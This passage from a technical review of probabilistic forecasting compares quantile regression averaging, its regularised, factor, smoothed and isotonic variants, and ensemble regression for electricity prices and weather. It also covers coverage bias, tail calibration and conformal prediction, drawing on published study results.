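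Even these tails don't cover the most extreme prices. Cornell and colleagues forecast no quantile above 97.5%, and they replaced the most extreme spikes in the training prices with the last ordinary price before each spike, because spikes made the forecasts worse at most quantile levels.

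## Fitting quantile regression averaging with limited data

NGR with one shared weight has four coefficients, whereas QRA on six point forecasts has seven at every quantile level, or 693 for the 99 percentiles of a single hour. Most studies estimate these from six months or a year of daily prices. Data are scarcest in the tails, the part of the distribution that risk managers care about most.

### Few outcomes, many coefficients

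In a 182-day training window, about 91 outcomes fall below the median, but on average only 1.8 fall below the 1% quantile, rising to 3.6 in a 364-day window. Even without predictors, a 1% quantile estimated from 182 Gaussian observations has a standard error of roughly 0.28 standard deviations, about three times the 0.09 for the median.

Adding predictors makes this worse. With six forecasts and an intercept, the 1% fit passes exactly through seven of the 182 prices and leaves at most one below it, so a few unusually low prices determine all seven coefficients.

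A counting argument bounds the effect of this on coverage. Suppose that tomorrow resembles the days in the window, and that the equation is refitted on the 182 days plus tomorrow. If tomorrow's price lies strictly above or below this joint fit, it lies on the same side of the fit made without it. Only prices exactly on the joint fit can fall on either side, and a fit with $k$ coefficients generally passes through $k$ prices. With $n$ days in the window, the share of new prices below the fitted quantile can therefore miss its target by up to $k/(n+1)$. At each end of an interval, that is 3.3 percentage points for six coefficients and 182 days, and 7.1 points for 25 forecasts plus an intercept and 364 days. At the outer quantiles the error mostly makes intervals too narrow, because the fit bends towards the extreme prices it touches.

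Estimating the coefficients accounts for only part of the narrowness. *Smoothing Quantile Regression Averaging* (Uniejewski, 2024) applied QRA to five forecasts of German prices with a 182-day window and tested it from mid-2017 to the end of 2023. QRA's 90% intervals contained 84.1% of outcomes, while those from historical simulation, which adds the quantiles of past errors to the average forecast, contained 87.0%. Historical simulation has no weights to estimate, yet its shortfall was still about half of QRA's. Prices became far more volatile during those years, and a window of past errors is slow to reflect such a change.

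Near-identical forecasts also make the weights unstable, as in the Washington ensemble. Suppose two models' forecasts usually differ by half a euro, say 50 and 50.5. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give 50.25, and weights of 3 and −2 give 49, so both pairs fit the training data almost equally well. But when the forecasts are 50 and 56, the first pair gives 53 and the second gives 38. Marcjasz and colleagues found QRA so vulnerable to poor inputs that they advised using only two or three forecasts.

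A longer window reduces this noise. *Averaging Predictive Distributions Across Calibration Windows for Day-Ahead Electricity Price Forecasting* notes that windows shorter than 14 days performed poorly. Since then, half a year has been a common window for small pools of forecasts, and the studies with 25 forecasts use a full year.

### Quantile crossing

Because each percentile has its own regression, neighbouring quantiles can cross. For example, if the 97% quantile is $5+1.10\,\bar x$ and the 98% quantile is $9+1.04\,\bar x$, where $\bar x$ is the average forecast, then at a forecast of 50 euros the quantiles are 60 and 61. At 100 euros they are 115 and 113, which is impossible because a price cannot be more likely to fall below 113 than below 115.

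Crossing tends to happen on unusual days. To see why, write the pinball loss as

$$\rho_\tau(y,q)=\max(q-y,\,0)+\tau\,(y-q).$$

Summed over the training window, the second term depends on the coefficients only through the average fitted value. A higher τ favours a higher average, so the average fitted value never falls as τ rises. For a linear equation, this average equals the fitted value at the average of the training forecasts, so the fitted quantiles are always in order at that point. Further away, they can cross because their slopes differ.

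Sorting the 99 percentiles for each hour, the usual remedy, always helps the score. If the fit at level $\tau$ gives $q$ and the fit at a higher level $\tau'$ gives a lower value $q'$, swapping them reduces the sum of the two losses by exactly

$$(\tau'-\tau)\,(q-q'),$$

whatever price occurs, because the first terms of the loss cancel. In the example this is 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 euros. Averaged over 99 percentiles it is 0.0002 euros, while average pinball losses on the German market are around 6 euros. Crossing is awkward for anyone who needs a proper distribution, but neighbouring percentiles that cross slightly cost almost nothing in accuracy.

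The forecaster can instead prevent crossing during the fit by estimating all 99 percentiles together and requiring each to be at least as high as the one below it on every training day. For 182 days and six forecasts, this replaces 99 small linear programmes with one that has 18,711 variables and 17,836 ordering constraints in addition to the usual ones. Sorting only reorders the fitted values, whereas the joint fit makes neighbouring percentiles restrict one another, so a noisy 1% fit has to be consistent with the better-determined 5% fit.

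Constraints guarantee the order of the quantiles on the training days, but a new day with unusual forecasts can still produce a crossing. Linear equations that never cross for any forecast must be parallel, which would fix the width of the intervals. Serafin and colleagues, Uniejewski, and Lipiecki and Uniejewski all sort the quantiles and do not compare sorting with constrained fits, so their results do not show how much constraints would improve price forecasts.

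### Factors from a large pool

*Principal component analysis* condenses many correlated series into a few uncorrelated ones, called factors. The first factor is the weighted combination that accounts for the most variation in the pool, the second accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. Price forecasts rise and fall together, so their first factor is close to their average.

Maciejowska, Nowotarski and Weron (2014), in *Probabilistic forecasting of electricity spot prices using Factor Quantile Regression Averaging*, replaced the forecasts in the quantile regression with such factors. They used 32 models of British half-hourly prices and a 184-day window, and tested the intervals on all 366 days of 2012. Ordinary QRA used five models they had picked by hand. A single factor worked best for probabilistic forecasts, so the equation had two coefficients.

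| Method | Coverage of 50% interval | Coverage of 90% interval | Winkler score, 50% | Winkler score, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single autoregression | 44.4 | 83.8 | 14.87 | 27.66 |
| QRA, five models | 45.7 | 85.1 | 13.72 | 25.40 |
| Factor QRA, 32 models | 46.7 | 86.8 | 14.04 | 25.11 |

The factor version had the best coverage, but its Winkler score was only 1% better than QRA's for the 90% intervals and 2% worse for the 50% intervals. Its main advantage is that nobody has to choose which models to include. With one factor, the method is practically QRM and, like QRM, lacks separate weights for each model.

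### A penalty that drops forecasts

The LASSO (least absolute shrinkage and selection operator) keeps the separate forecasts and charges for using them. It minimises

$$\sum_i\rho_\tau(y_i,\hat q_i)+\lambda\sum_{m=1}^{M}|\beta_{m,\tau}| ,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the charge. A forecast keeps a weight only if it reduces the pinball loss by more than $\lambda$ per unit of weight. Otherwise its weight becomes exactly zero. The penalty is linear apart from its kink at zero, so the problem is still a linear programme, and the forecaster can let a different set of models survive at each quantile.

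In *Regularized Quantile Regression Averaging for probabilistic electricity price forecasting*, Uniejewski and Weron (2019) pooled 25 forecasts from one autoregressive model fitted to windows of eight weeks to two years. They tried 20 values of $\lambda$, including zero, and compared the method with nearly 30 benchmarks. The final version of the study uses a 364-day window for the quantile regression and test periods of 825 days in Poland and 1,464 days in the Nordic market. In his doctoral thesis, *Forecasting wholesale electricity prices to support decision-making in power companies*, Uniejewski (2023) reports that the method reduces pinball loss by about 2–3% relative to the other QRA-type methods, depending on the market.

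The thesis also says that the penalty solved the problem of overly narrow distributions, but Uniejewski's smoothing paper says that the penalty only partly solved it. The smoothing paper's claim is plausible, because the LASSO reduces the noise from surplus coefficients but cannot make last year's errors representative of this year's.

A drawback of the method is that the penalty also shrinks the weights it doesn't set to zero. When two forecasts are nearly identical, the choice between them is almost arbitrary. The method also requires choosing $\lambda$. Uniejewski and Weron had the most success with the Bayesian information criterion, which weighs the fit in the training window against the number of nonzero weights. Selecting from 20 values for each percentile and hour means fitting 47,520 regressions a day instead of 2,376.

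### Averaging over window lengths

Serafin and colleagues kept the equation unchanged and fitted it to training windows of different lengths. For each hour, they averaged the probabilities from the resulting predictive distributions. Averaging partly cancels the noise in the separate fits and hedges between short and long windows.

They tested this on the Nord Pool and Commonwealth Edison data described earlier. For QRA, averaging the forecasts from all 51 windows of 14 to 364 days, in weekly steps, was among the best approaches. The same average of QRM forecasts had a lower pinball loss than QRM with any single window, even the best one chosen in hindsight.

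QRM did better still with only six windows: 14, 21 and 28 days plus 308, 336 and 364, or the same long windows plus 14, 42 and 70 days. In both markets these two sets significantly outperformed all the others. The forecaster doesn't have to commit to a single window, but six windows take six times as much computing as one, and the result is no longer a single equation that anyone can inspect. If every window gives intervals that are too narrow in the same place, the average will be too narrow there too.

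### Smoothing the loss

Smoothing QRA changes the pinball loss itself. Uniejewski replaced it with a version that has no kink, following a method that Fernandes, Guerre and Horta published in 2021. One can think of the smoothed loss as the average pinball loss after blurring each price with Gaussian noise:

$$\rho^{H}_\tau(y,q)=\mathbb E\bigl[\rho_\tau(y+HZ,\,q)\bigr],\qquad Z\sim\mathcal N(0,1).$$

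The bandwidth $H$ sets the amount of smoothing, and at $H=0$ the method is ordinary QRA. With $H>0$, the fit depends on all nearby prices instead of only the few it passes through, so it varies less from sample to sample. Fernandes and colleagues showed that smoothing lowers the mean squared error of the estimates.

Blurring also moves the quantiles outwards. For a single price, the ordinary loss is smallest when the quantile forecast equals the price, but the smoothed loss at the 5% level is smallest when the forecast is 1.645$H$ below it. Uniejewski set the bandwidth $H$ by a rule of thumb: 1.06 times the standard deviation of the residuals (or their interquartile range, if smaller), divided by the fifth root of the number of days. For 182 days and Gaussian errors, $H$ is 0.37 standard deviations, and the blurred distribution is about 7% wider than the original.

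He tested smoothing on German and Spanish prices over 2,377 days. The five point forecasts came from one autoregressive model applied to prices transformed in five ways. Besides QRA and QRM, he included a variant that runs a separate quantile regression on each forecast and averages the five resulting distributions. The table gives each result first without smoothing, then with it.

| Variant | Coverage of 90% interval, Germany | Coverage of 90% interval, Spain | Pinball loss, Germany | Pinball loss, Spain |
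|---|---|---|---|---|
| QRA | 84.1 → 86.7 | 84.0 → 87.0 | 5.869 → 5.844 | 3.727 → 3.713 |
| QRM | 85.5 → 87.6 | 85.9 → 88.0 | 5.805 → 5.791 | 3.700 → 3.691 |
| Separate regressions, averaged | 86.2 → 88.1 | 86.7 → 88.6 | 5.785 → 5.782 | 3.681 → 3.679 |

Coverage improved everywhere, by about two to three percentage points. A uniform widening would do almost exactly the same, since with Gaussian errors, widening an interval with 84.1% coverage by 7% raises its coverage to 86.7%. The pinball loss over all percentiles fell by less than half a percent. For the ten outermost percentiles, QRA's loss fell by more, 2.4% in Germany and 1.8% in Spain. Changing from QRA to separate regressions reduced the overall German loss by 1.4%, several times as much as smoothing QRA did.

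Smoothing therefore compensates for narrow intervals whatever their cause, including a market that has become more volatile since the window began, but it doesn't identify the cause. If the original intervals were already right, the smoothed ones would be too wide, and the excess shrinks only slowly with more data. With ten years of daily prices, they would still be about 2% wider. The bandwidth rule is borrowed from general statistics, and Uniejewski leaves the search for a better one to future work.

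### Letting disagreement set the width

Ordinary QRA does not widen its intervals when the forecasts disagree, and more training data would not change this, because the limitation comes from the form of the equation. Maciejowska, Serafin and Uniejewski (2023), in *Probabilistic forecasting with a hybrid Factor-QRA approach*, addressed this limitation by standardising the forecasts before extracting factors.

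Their pool was 673 forecasts, from one autoregressive model fitted to every window between 56 and 728 days. For each hour they subtracted the mean $\hat\mu$ of the 673 forecasts and divided by their standard deviation $\hat\sigma$, and they did the same to the price. They then extracted up to six factors, fitted the quantile regression on the standardised scale and converted its quantile $\hat q^{*}$ back:

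$$\hat q=\hat\mu+\hat\sigma\,\hat q^{*}.$$

If the standardised 5% and 95% quantiles are −2 and 2.5 and the mean forecast is 60 euros, the interval runs from 56 to 65 when $\hat\sigma=2$ and from 48 to 75 when $\hat\sigma=6$. Its width is proportional to the members' disagreement as long as the standardised quantiles stay the same. Unlike NGR, this equation has no constant term to keep the distribution from collapsing when the members agree.

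Maciejowska and colleagues also pooled all 24 hours in one regression. The 182-day window then contains 4,368 cases, with about 44 below the 1% quantile instead of two. The drawback is that every hour has the same coefficients, although night and evening prices behave differently.

The table counts the hours of the day, out of 24, for which the 98% intervals passed Christoffersen's test at the 5% level. The test period was 2,377 days for German day-ahead prices and 778 days for the other two series.

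| Method | German day-ahead | German intraday | Polish day-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| QRA, six forecasts | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| QRM, six forecasts | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Factor QRA, not standardised | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| Factor QRA, standardised | 19 | 23 | 19 |

Both factor versions pooled the hours and used the same 673 forecasts, so the large difference between them comes from standardising. The improvement was less widespread for narrower intervals. At the 80% level, the standardised version passed in 17 hours for the German intraday market but only four for Poland. No method passed in any hour for German day-ahead prices, which the authors attribute to the turmoil of 2021–2023.

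The study reports coverage and the trading profits of a simulated battery, but not pinball loss or CRPS, so it doesn't show whether the better-calibrated intervals were also as sharp as they could be. The profits had no clear relation to coverage. The standardised factors were among the most profitable inputs in calmer periods, while the unstandardised ones earned the most in 2021–2022.

### Non-negative weights: isotonic QRA

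Lipiecki and Uniejewski reasoned that if one point forecast rises and the others stay the same, no quantile of the price should fall. In a linear equation, this means that no weight can be negative. They call the result *isotonic* QRA because each quantile rises or stays the same as the forecasts rise. The constraint doesn't force the quantiles to rise with τ, so the percentiles can still cross and need sorting.

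The intercept remains free and the weights need not sum to one, so the quantiles can lie outside the range of the point forecasts, unlike those from the constrained averaging of Wang, Zhang and colleagues.

The constraint limits the effects of collinearity by preventing large offsetting weights on near-identical forecasts. The best fit then usually sets many weights to exactly zero, much as EMOS+ drops redundant weather members. Isotonic QRA therefore selects forecasts much like the LASSO, but it has no penalty to tune and does not shrink the remaining weights towards zero.

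#### The pool and the test

The 25 members were neural networks with five hidden neurons each. Their inputs were recent prices, forecasts of demand and of wind and solar output, the prices of coal, gas, oil and carbon allowances, and the day of the week. Lipiecki and Uniejewski retrained them daily on the previous 1,456 days, separately for each hour. The networks differed only because of randomness in training, so they were exchangeable.

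Lipiecki and Uniejewski sorted the 25 forecasts for each hour and used the sorted values as predictors instead of averaging them. The first predictor is then the lowest forecast, the 13th the median and the 25th the highest. This lets a linear equation respond to disagreement among the forecasts. Suppose that the 95% quantile is 4 + 0.4 × lowest + 0.8 × highest, and the 5% quantile is −6 + 0.8 × lowest + 0.4 × highest. The interval between them has width 10 + 0.4 × (highest − lowest), although no weight is negative.

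The test covered German day-ahead prices from 2020 to 2024, a period that includes the pandemic and the energy crisis after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Every method used a rolling window of 364 days. The competing methods were ordinary QRA, QRM, the LASSO version, historical simulation, conformal prediction (which builds symmetric intervals from the size of past errors) and isotonic distributional regression, which estimates a whole distribution under a similar order constraint. The table gives the CRPS for each year, without the factor 2, and the computing time for one day's forecasts on a single processor thread.

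| Method | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Seconds per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical simulation | 1.541 | 4.541 | 11.272 | 5.728 | 7.759 | 0.001 |
| Conformal prediction | 1.547 | 4.529 | 11.314 | 5.697 | 7.774 | 0.001 |
| Isotonic distributional regression | 1.582 | 4.681 | 11.428 | 5.023 | 7.779 | 0.1 |
| QRA | 1.633 | 4.705 | 11.763 | 5.396 | 7.782 | 30 |
| QRM | 1.550 | 4.341 | 11.013 | 5.266 | 7.607 | 10 |
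| LASSO QRA | 1.521 | 4.219 | 11.003 | 5.103 | 7.492 | 600 |
| Isotonic QRA | 1.521 | 4.225 | 11.014 | 5.134 | 7.482 | 20 |

Ordinary QRA was the worst method in four of the five years, as expected when fitting 26 coefficients per percentile to one year of data. Averaged over the years, isotonic QRA's CRPS was 6% lower than QRA's and 1.3% lower than QRM's. The LASSO's average CRPS was slightly lower still, but the difference between the LASSO and isotonic QRA was significant only in 2024, when isotonic QRA was better. In 2022, the most turbulent year, QRM did as well as either of them with only two coefficients.

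#### Tails and computing time

Isotonic QRA improved on QRA more in the tails, by 28% for the 98% interval compared with 9% for the 80% interval. For the 98% interval, the average pinball loss of the two end points was 0.781 for isotonic QRA, 0.788 for the LASSO, 0.855 for QRM and 1.088 for QRA. Isotonic QRA beat QRM by 9%, probably because QRM uses only the average of the networks and so cannot account for their disagreement.

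Lipiecki and Uniejewski checked the 80%, 90%, 96% and 98% intervals for coverage and for *tail bias*, the difference between the shares of outcomes above and below the interval. Isotonic QRA, the LASSO and QRM had small errors on both measures, with isotonic QRA slightly but consistently the best. Ordinary QRA left too many outcomes outside the intervals, though they were split fairly evenly between the two sides. Historical simulation and conformal prediction came close to the right coverage at 96% and 98%, but the outcomes outside their intervals were split unevenly. Isotonic distributional regression did poorly on both measures.

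Isotonic QRA gave a positive weight to 14.2% of the forecasts on average, or between three and four of the 25, and the LASSO kept 12.3%. Both relied mainly on the extreme forecasts, choosing the lowest more often for the low quantiles and the highest more often for the high quantiles. The selected forecasts thus contain information about disagreement among the forecasts that averaging would remove.

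The constraint also makes the linear programme smaller. Standard software splits each coefficient into a positive and a negative part, and isotonic QRA drops the negative part of each forecast's coefficient. Over the five-year test, 20 seconds a day adds up to about ten hours, while the LASSO's 600 seconds a day add up to nearly 13 days.

Isotonic QRA rules out negative weights, which can be useful. If a model fitted to the last two months forecasts 60 euros and one fitted to two years forecasts 50, prices may still be rising, and weights of 1.3 and −0.3 would extrapolate to 63. The constraint does little harm with 25 networks that differ only by chance, because a gap between two of them doesn't indicate where the market is heading. It could do more harm in a pool of models with different training windows or inputs, but the German study doesn't include such a pool.

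## Calibration and sharpness of the two methods

NGR, QRA and QRM can give intervals of different widths from the same members because their equations treat disagreement among the members differently. The form of each equation also determines how much calibration the fit ensures, both in the training window and on new data.

### Disagreement in the equations

In the version of NGR that Jewson, Brix and Ziehmann proposed, the standard deviation of the forecast is a linear function of the ensemble standard deviation $s$. Let $m$ be the ensemble mean and $z_\tau$ the τ-quantile of the standard normal distribution, for example 1.645 at the 95% level. The forecast quantile is then

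$$q_\tau=a+b\,m+z_\tau(\gamma+\delta s)=(a+z_\tau\gamma)+b\,m+(z_\tau\delta)\,s .$$

At any fixed quantile level this is linear in $m$ and $s$, so a quantile regression on $m$ and $s$ contains this form of NGR as a special case. With $a=0.5$, $b=0.95$, $\gamma=0.6$ and $\delta=0.9$, the 95% quantile has an intercept of 1.49, a weight of 0.95 on the mean and a weight of 1.48 on the standard deviation. For a mean of 12 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.8, this quantile is 14.1 degrees.

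The quantile regression is more flexible than NGR. NGR forces the weights on $s$ at 5% and 95% to be equal and opposite, while a quantile regression can let disagreement raise the 95% quantile a lot and lower the 5% quantile only a little. However, the quantile regression needs three coefficients per level, or 297 for the 99 percentiles, while NGR needs four for the whole distribution.

The usual NGR equation makes the *variance* linear in $s^2$, so its quantiles contain $z_\tau\sqrt{c+d\,s^2}$, which is not linear in $s$. No fixed set of predictors makes this term linear unless the ratio of $c$ to $d$ is known beforehand. The two forms differ little at ordinary spreads. With $c=1.0$ and $d=1.2$, the variance form gives forecast standard deviations of 1.33 and 2.02 degrees at $s=0.8$ and $s=1.6$, and the linear form above gives 1.32 and 2.04. At $s=0.4$ they differ more, with 1.09 for the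 variance form and 0.96 for the linear form, because the variance form flattens out when the members nearly agree.

Ordinary QRA has no term for the size of the disagreement. With two members, its equation at any level splits into a part for the average and a part for the signed difference:

$$\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2=(\beta_1+\beta_2)\,\frac{x_1+x_2}{2}+(\beta_1-\beta_2)\,\frac{x_1-x_2}{2}.$$

With equal weights, quantile regression averaging gives the same quantiles for forecasts of 50 and 56 euros as for 53 and 53. With unequal weights, the difference between the two forecasts affects the quantiles, but its effect changes sign when the members swap values.

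If the members are exchangeable, more data would not make QRA better than QRM. Swapping the weights of two exchangeable members leaves the expected pinball loss unchanged. Averaging the weights over all orderings of the members makes them equal, and because the loss is convex, this cannot raise it. Equal weights are therefore among the best that QRA could learn, and QRA with equal weights is QRM.

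Sorting the members first restores the information. If $x_{(1)}\le\dots\le x_{(M)}$ are the sorted members, the average distance between two members drawn at random is

$$\frac{2}{M^2}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(2i-M-1)\,x_{(i)},$$

which is linear in the sorted values. For 50 and 56 it is 3 euros. A quantile regression on sorted members therefore contains an NGR-type equation in which the standard deviation depends linearly on this distance.

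The non-negative weights of isotonic QRA limit how much a wider ensemble range can widen the intervals. If the weights sum to about one at every level, each extra euro between the lowest and highest member can widen an interval by at most about one euro. Any further widening has to come from the intercept, which is the same every day. This could matter for a strongly underdispersed ensemble, whose errors may be several times its range.

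| Method | Interval for members 50 and 56, compared with 53 and 53 |
|---|---|
| NGR | Wider whenever $d$ is positive |
| QRM, or QRA with equal weights | Identical |
| QRA with unequal weights | Wider or narrower, depending on which member is higher |
| QRA on sorted members | Wider if the training data support it |
| Quantile regression on $m$ and $s$ | Wider if the training data support it |

Suppose the members agree on half of the days, when the forecast errors have a standard deviation of 1, and disagree on the other half, when it is 2. A method that cannot respond to disagreement can reach 90% coverage with an interval 5.23 units wide every day, but the interval would contain 99.1% of outcomes on the days of agreement and 80.9% on the others. A method that responds fully would cover 90% on both kinds of day with widths of 3.29 and 6.58. Its average width would be 4.93, which is about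 6% narrower. Overall coverage is 90% in both cases, so it cannot be used to tell the methods apart.

### What the fit ensures in the training window

Quantile regression matches the nominal frequencies in the training window almost by construction. Koenker (2017), in *Quantile regression 40 years on*, gives the exact statement. If the equation has an intercept and $p$ coefficients in total, and $N$ of the $n$ training outcomes lie strictly below the fit, then

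$$\frac{N}{n}\le\tau\le\frac{N+p}{n}.$$

For the 5% quantile and 182 days, QRM has two coefficients, so eight or nine prices lie below the fit. QRA on six forecasts has seven coefficients, so three to nine prices can lie below it.

The optimality condition for the intercept also applies to every predictor. Apart from outcomes exactly on the fit, the misses in the training window are therefore uncorrelated with each forecast in the equation, so they cannot cluster on days with high price forecasts. They can still cluster on days when the forecasts disagree, as in the example above, because disagreement is not a predictor. Adding $s$ to the equation, or sorting the members, extends the condition to disagreement.

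NGR has a much weaker property. When a Gaussian NGR minimises the average CRPS, the slope with respect to the constant $a$ must be zero at the minimum, which gives

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Phi(z_i)=\frac12 .$$

Since $\Phi(z_i)$ is the PIT value of case $i$, the PIT values in the training window average exactly one half. If $c$ is positive, the derivative of the mean CRPS with respect to $c$ must be zero, which requires a weighted average of the density $\varphi(z_i)$ to equal 0.282, its average for Gaussian errors. These conditions fix the centre and overall width of the PIT histogram but not its shape, so the Gaussian fits at Innsbruck could minimise the CRPS and still have a W-shaped histogram.

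NGR is calibrated only if the distribution family is right and the mean and variance depend on the ensemble as the equation assumes. Mayer and colleagues consider having to choose a family a key drawback of such methods. Quantile regression needs no family, and the share of observations below each predicted quantile departs from the nominal level only on new data.

### New data

The counting argument in the discussion of limited data puts a ceiling on quantile regression's coverage error. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation*, worked out its typical size and direction. They assumed conditions that favour the method: independent cases, Gaussian predictors, and true quantiles that are linear in those predictors. With $d$ predictors, $n$ training cases and a small ratio $d/n$, the share of new outcomes below the fitted α-quantile,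 for α above one half, is approximately

$$\alpha-\left(\alpha-\tfrac12\right)\frac dn ,$$

whatever the distribution of the noise. With ten cases per predictor, a 90% quantile covers about 86% of new outcomes. Lower quantiles err by the same amount in the other direction, so intervals come out too narrow at both ends.

Errors in the weights make the fitted quantile too high on some days and too low on others. Above the median, the density of outcomes usually falls as the value rises, so setting the quantile too low loses more coverage than setting it too high by the same amount gains. If a Gaussian 90% quantile is 0.3 standard deviations too high on half of the days and 0.3 too low on the other half, its coverage is 94.3% on the first half and 83.7% on the second, averaging 89.0%. Bai and colleagues found that errors in the intercept can raise or lower coverage, but errors in the weights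 always reduce it.

The formula fits the German and Spanish price results reasonably well. With five forecasts and 182 days, a 90% interval from QRA should lose about 2.5 percentage points of coverage, and one from QRM about 0.5. The predicted gap between the methods is therefore 2.0 points, and Uniejewski measured gaps of 1.4 in Germany and 1.9 in Spain. But QRA's total shortfall was about six points in each market, so more than half of it probably has another cause, such as the rise in volatility.

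Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2025), in *Correcting the Coverage Bias of Quantile Regression*, simulated the problem with 300 training cases and a 90% quantile. The shortfall was already visible with 15 or 30 predictors, and with 90 predictors the share of misses was more than double the intended 10%. They propose three corrections, and the two simplest are easy to apply to QRA:

- *Adjusting the level.* The forecaster fits a more extreme quantile than the one wanted. Solving the formula of Bai and colleagues for α shows by how much. To get 95% coverage from six forecasts and 182 days, one would fit the 96.5% quantile.
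- *Adding a constant.* The forecaster shifts the fitted quantile outwards by the same amount every day.

Leave-one-out checks can determine the size of either adjustment. For each day in the training window, one refits the equation without that day and notes whether that day's outcome lies below the new fit. Gibbs and colleagues showed that a single fit contains the information needed for all these checks, which saves 182 refits per percentile in the price example.

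Adjusting the level worked in their simulations with at least ten cases per predictor. With fewer, even a level close to 100% left too many misses, and they had to add a penalty on the size of the weights. The outermost percentiles of QRA may reach this limit with many more cases per predictor. For a 99% quantile from six forecasts and 182 days, the formula gives a level of 100.7%, which is impossible. For QRM it gives 99.3%. These figures are rough guides because the formula assumes independent days, and electricity prices on neighbouring days are not independent.

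### Tail calibration

A flat PIT histogram says little about extremes, because only a few of its cases come from extreme days. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* uses a separate definition for outcomes above a high threshold $t$. A forecast is *tail calibrated* at $t$ if it meets two conditions:

- The outcome exceeds $t$ as often as the forecasts imply on average. The ratio of observed to forecast exceedances, called the occurrence ratio, should be one.
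- When the outcome does exceed $t$, its position within the part of the forecast distribution above $t$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1.

The first condition concerns how often extremes happen and the second how severe they are.

Minimising a proper score does not ensure tail calibration if the model is wrong. The study illustrates this with a simulation that mixes two forecasts, one calibrated overall but not in the tail and the other calibrated only in the tail. The mixture with the best log score gave the first forecast a weight of 0.72. It scored 1.52, against 1.53 and 1.58 for the two forecasts alone, but was calibrated neither overall nor in the tail. It scored best because its gain in information outweighed its loss of calibration.

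The main test used 72-hour wind forecasts from the Met Office's global ensemble at 124 British stations. The researchers trained a truncated normal NGR on data from April 2019 to December 2020 and tested it on the following 15 months. They set the threshold at 12.5 metres per second, which about 2.5% of the training observations exceeded. The ordinary fit, which minimised the CRPS, was well calibrated overall, but its tail was too light for strong winds.

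They then added one of three terms to the CRPS during training: a penalty on overall miscalibration, a penalty on tail miscalibration, or the *threshold-weighted CRPS*, which integrates the same squared difference as the CRPS but only above the threshold. The table gives the percentage change in each measure relative to the ordinary fit, with positive numbers for improvements.

| Measure | Overall penalty | Tail penalty | Weighted CRPS |
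|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS | −0.3 | −4.8 | −0.1 |
| Threshold-weighted CRPS | −1.0 | −1.2 | +0.1 |
| Overall calibration | +17.1 | −187.2 | −13.6 |
| Tail calibration | −10.5 | +65.4 | +44.8 |

The tail penalty made tail calibration 65% better and overall calibration 187% worse. The ordinary fit was already well calibrated overall, so the 187% is relative to a small error, and in absolute terms the gain in the tail was larger than the loss elsewhere. The CRPS also became almost 5% worse, which is harder to justify. The threshold-weighted CRPS became slightly worse too, so the forecasts for strong winds were better calibrated but no more accurate. Training with the weighted CRPS gave about two thirds of the improvement in tail calibration with almost no loss elsewhere, and seems the better choice for most users.

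Using more flexible models did not fix tail calibration. The researchers trained 100 distributional regression networks on the same data, varying only the randomness of training. The networks had almost the same CRPS and overall calibration, but their tail calibration ranged from fairly good to severely wrong. The weighted CRPS improved their average tail calibration by 49%, while the tail penalty improved it by only 2%. The researchers also trained 100 generative networks, which produce samples and assume no distribution family, and all 100 had miscalibrated tails.

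### Record heat

The Gaussian can also be wrong in the opposite direction. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, compared forecasts of extreme heat over land worldwide in 2022, at lead times from 12 hours to five days. They defined a record as a temperature above the 1979–2017 maximum for the same place, month and hour. The forecasts came from ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, the same ensemble after NGR, and two AI ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2.

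They fitted a Gaussian NGR with the usual variance equation at each of about 350,000 grid cells, using forecasts from 2018 and 2019. For speed, they estimated the mean by least squares, including a yearly cycle, and then regressed the squared errors on the ensemble variance, instead of minimising the CRPS.

The table gives results for forecasts three days ahead, except for the last column, which covers all lead times. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and the outcome, coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. The two skill columns give the improvement over the raw physics-based ensemble.

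| Forecast | CRPS skill (%) | Brier skill for records (%) | Occurrence ratio for records | Records above every member (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw physics-based | 0 | 0 | 1.48 | 39–45 |
| Physics-based with NGR | 14 | 14 | 0.72 | 9–16 |
| WeatherGen | 17 | 21 | 0.94–0.96 | 11–21 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 25 | 24 | 0.97 | 9–17 |

Records occurred 48% more often than the raw ensemble implied. NGR overcorrected, and its forecasts implied about 1.4 records for each one that occurred. It also reduced the share of records above every member to the level of the AI ensembles, but this measure favors wide forecasts, because their highest members are more likely to lie above the outcome. On the Brier score, which also penalizes false alarms, NGR closed only a little over half of the gap to the AI ensembles.

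Wessel and colleagues suggest that the Gaussian's tail is too heavy for record temperatures. This may be part of the explanation, but the occurrence ratio after NGR was already 0.89 at the 90th percentile of past temperatures, where tail shape should matter less. The forecasts may therefore have been somewhat too warm or too wide in general. The coefficients came from forecasts three to four years old, so the distributions would have been too wide if the ensemble's errors had shrunk since then. The test does not distinguish between these causes.

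The results also depend on which dataset is treated as the truth. The main comparison used ECMWF's high-resolution analysis, a gridded estimate of the weather, which contained 795,818 records. ERA5, an older and coarser reconstruction, contained 622,799, and only 317,268 were in both. Against ERA5, the AI ensembles lost much of their advantage over the raw ensemble and did worse than it on records at some lead times. Against 5,778 weather stations, they again outperformed it.

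In the NGR forecasts, the truncated normal gave too little probability to strong winds, and the Gaussian gave too much to record heat. These results give no general rule for correcting the tail, so a forecaster has to check it separately for each quantity.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction corrects coverage without assuming a distribution family for the errors. The simplest version starts from any point forecast. Suppose a forecaster has 182 past absolute errors and the next one is equally likely to take any rank among the 183. The probability that it is no larger than the 165th smallest past error is then 165/183, or 90.2%. An interval that extends by the 165th smallest error on either side of the point forecast therefore has at least 90% coverage.

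The argument assumes that the days, not the ensemble members, are *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling the order of past and new days leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Seasons, trends and market crises all violate this assumption. In Uniejewski's test on German and Spanish prices, the 90% conformal intervals contained 87.8% and 87.6% of outcomes, which is closer to 90% than QRA's 84% but still too low. Better coverage did not make the forecasts more accurate overall. In Germany their average pinball loss was 5.873, about the same as QRA's and higher than QRM's.

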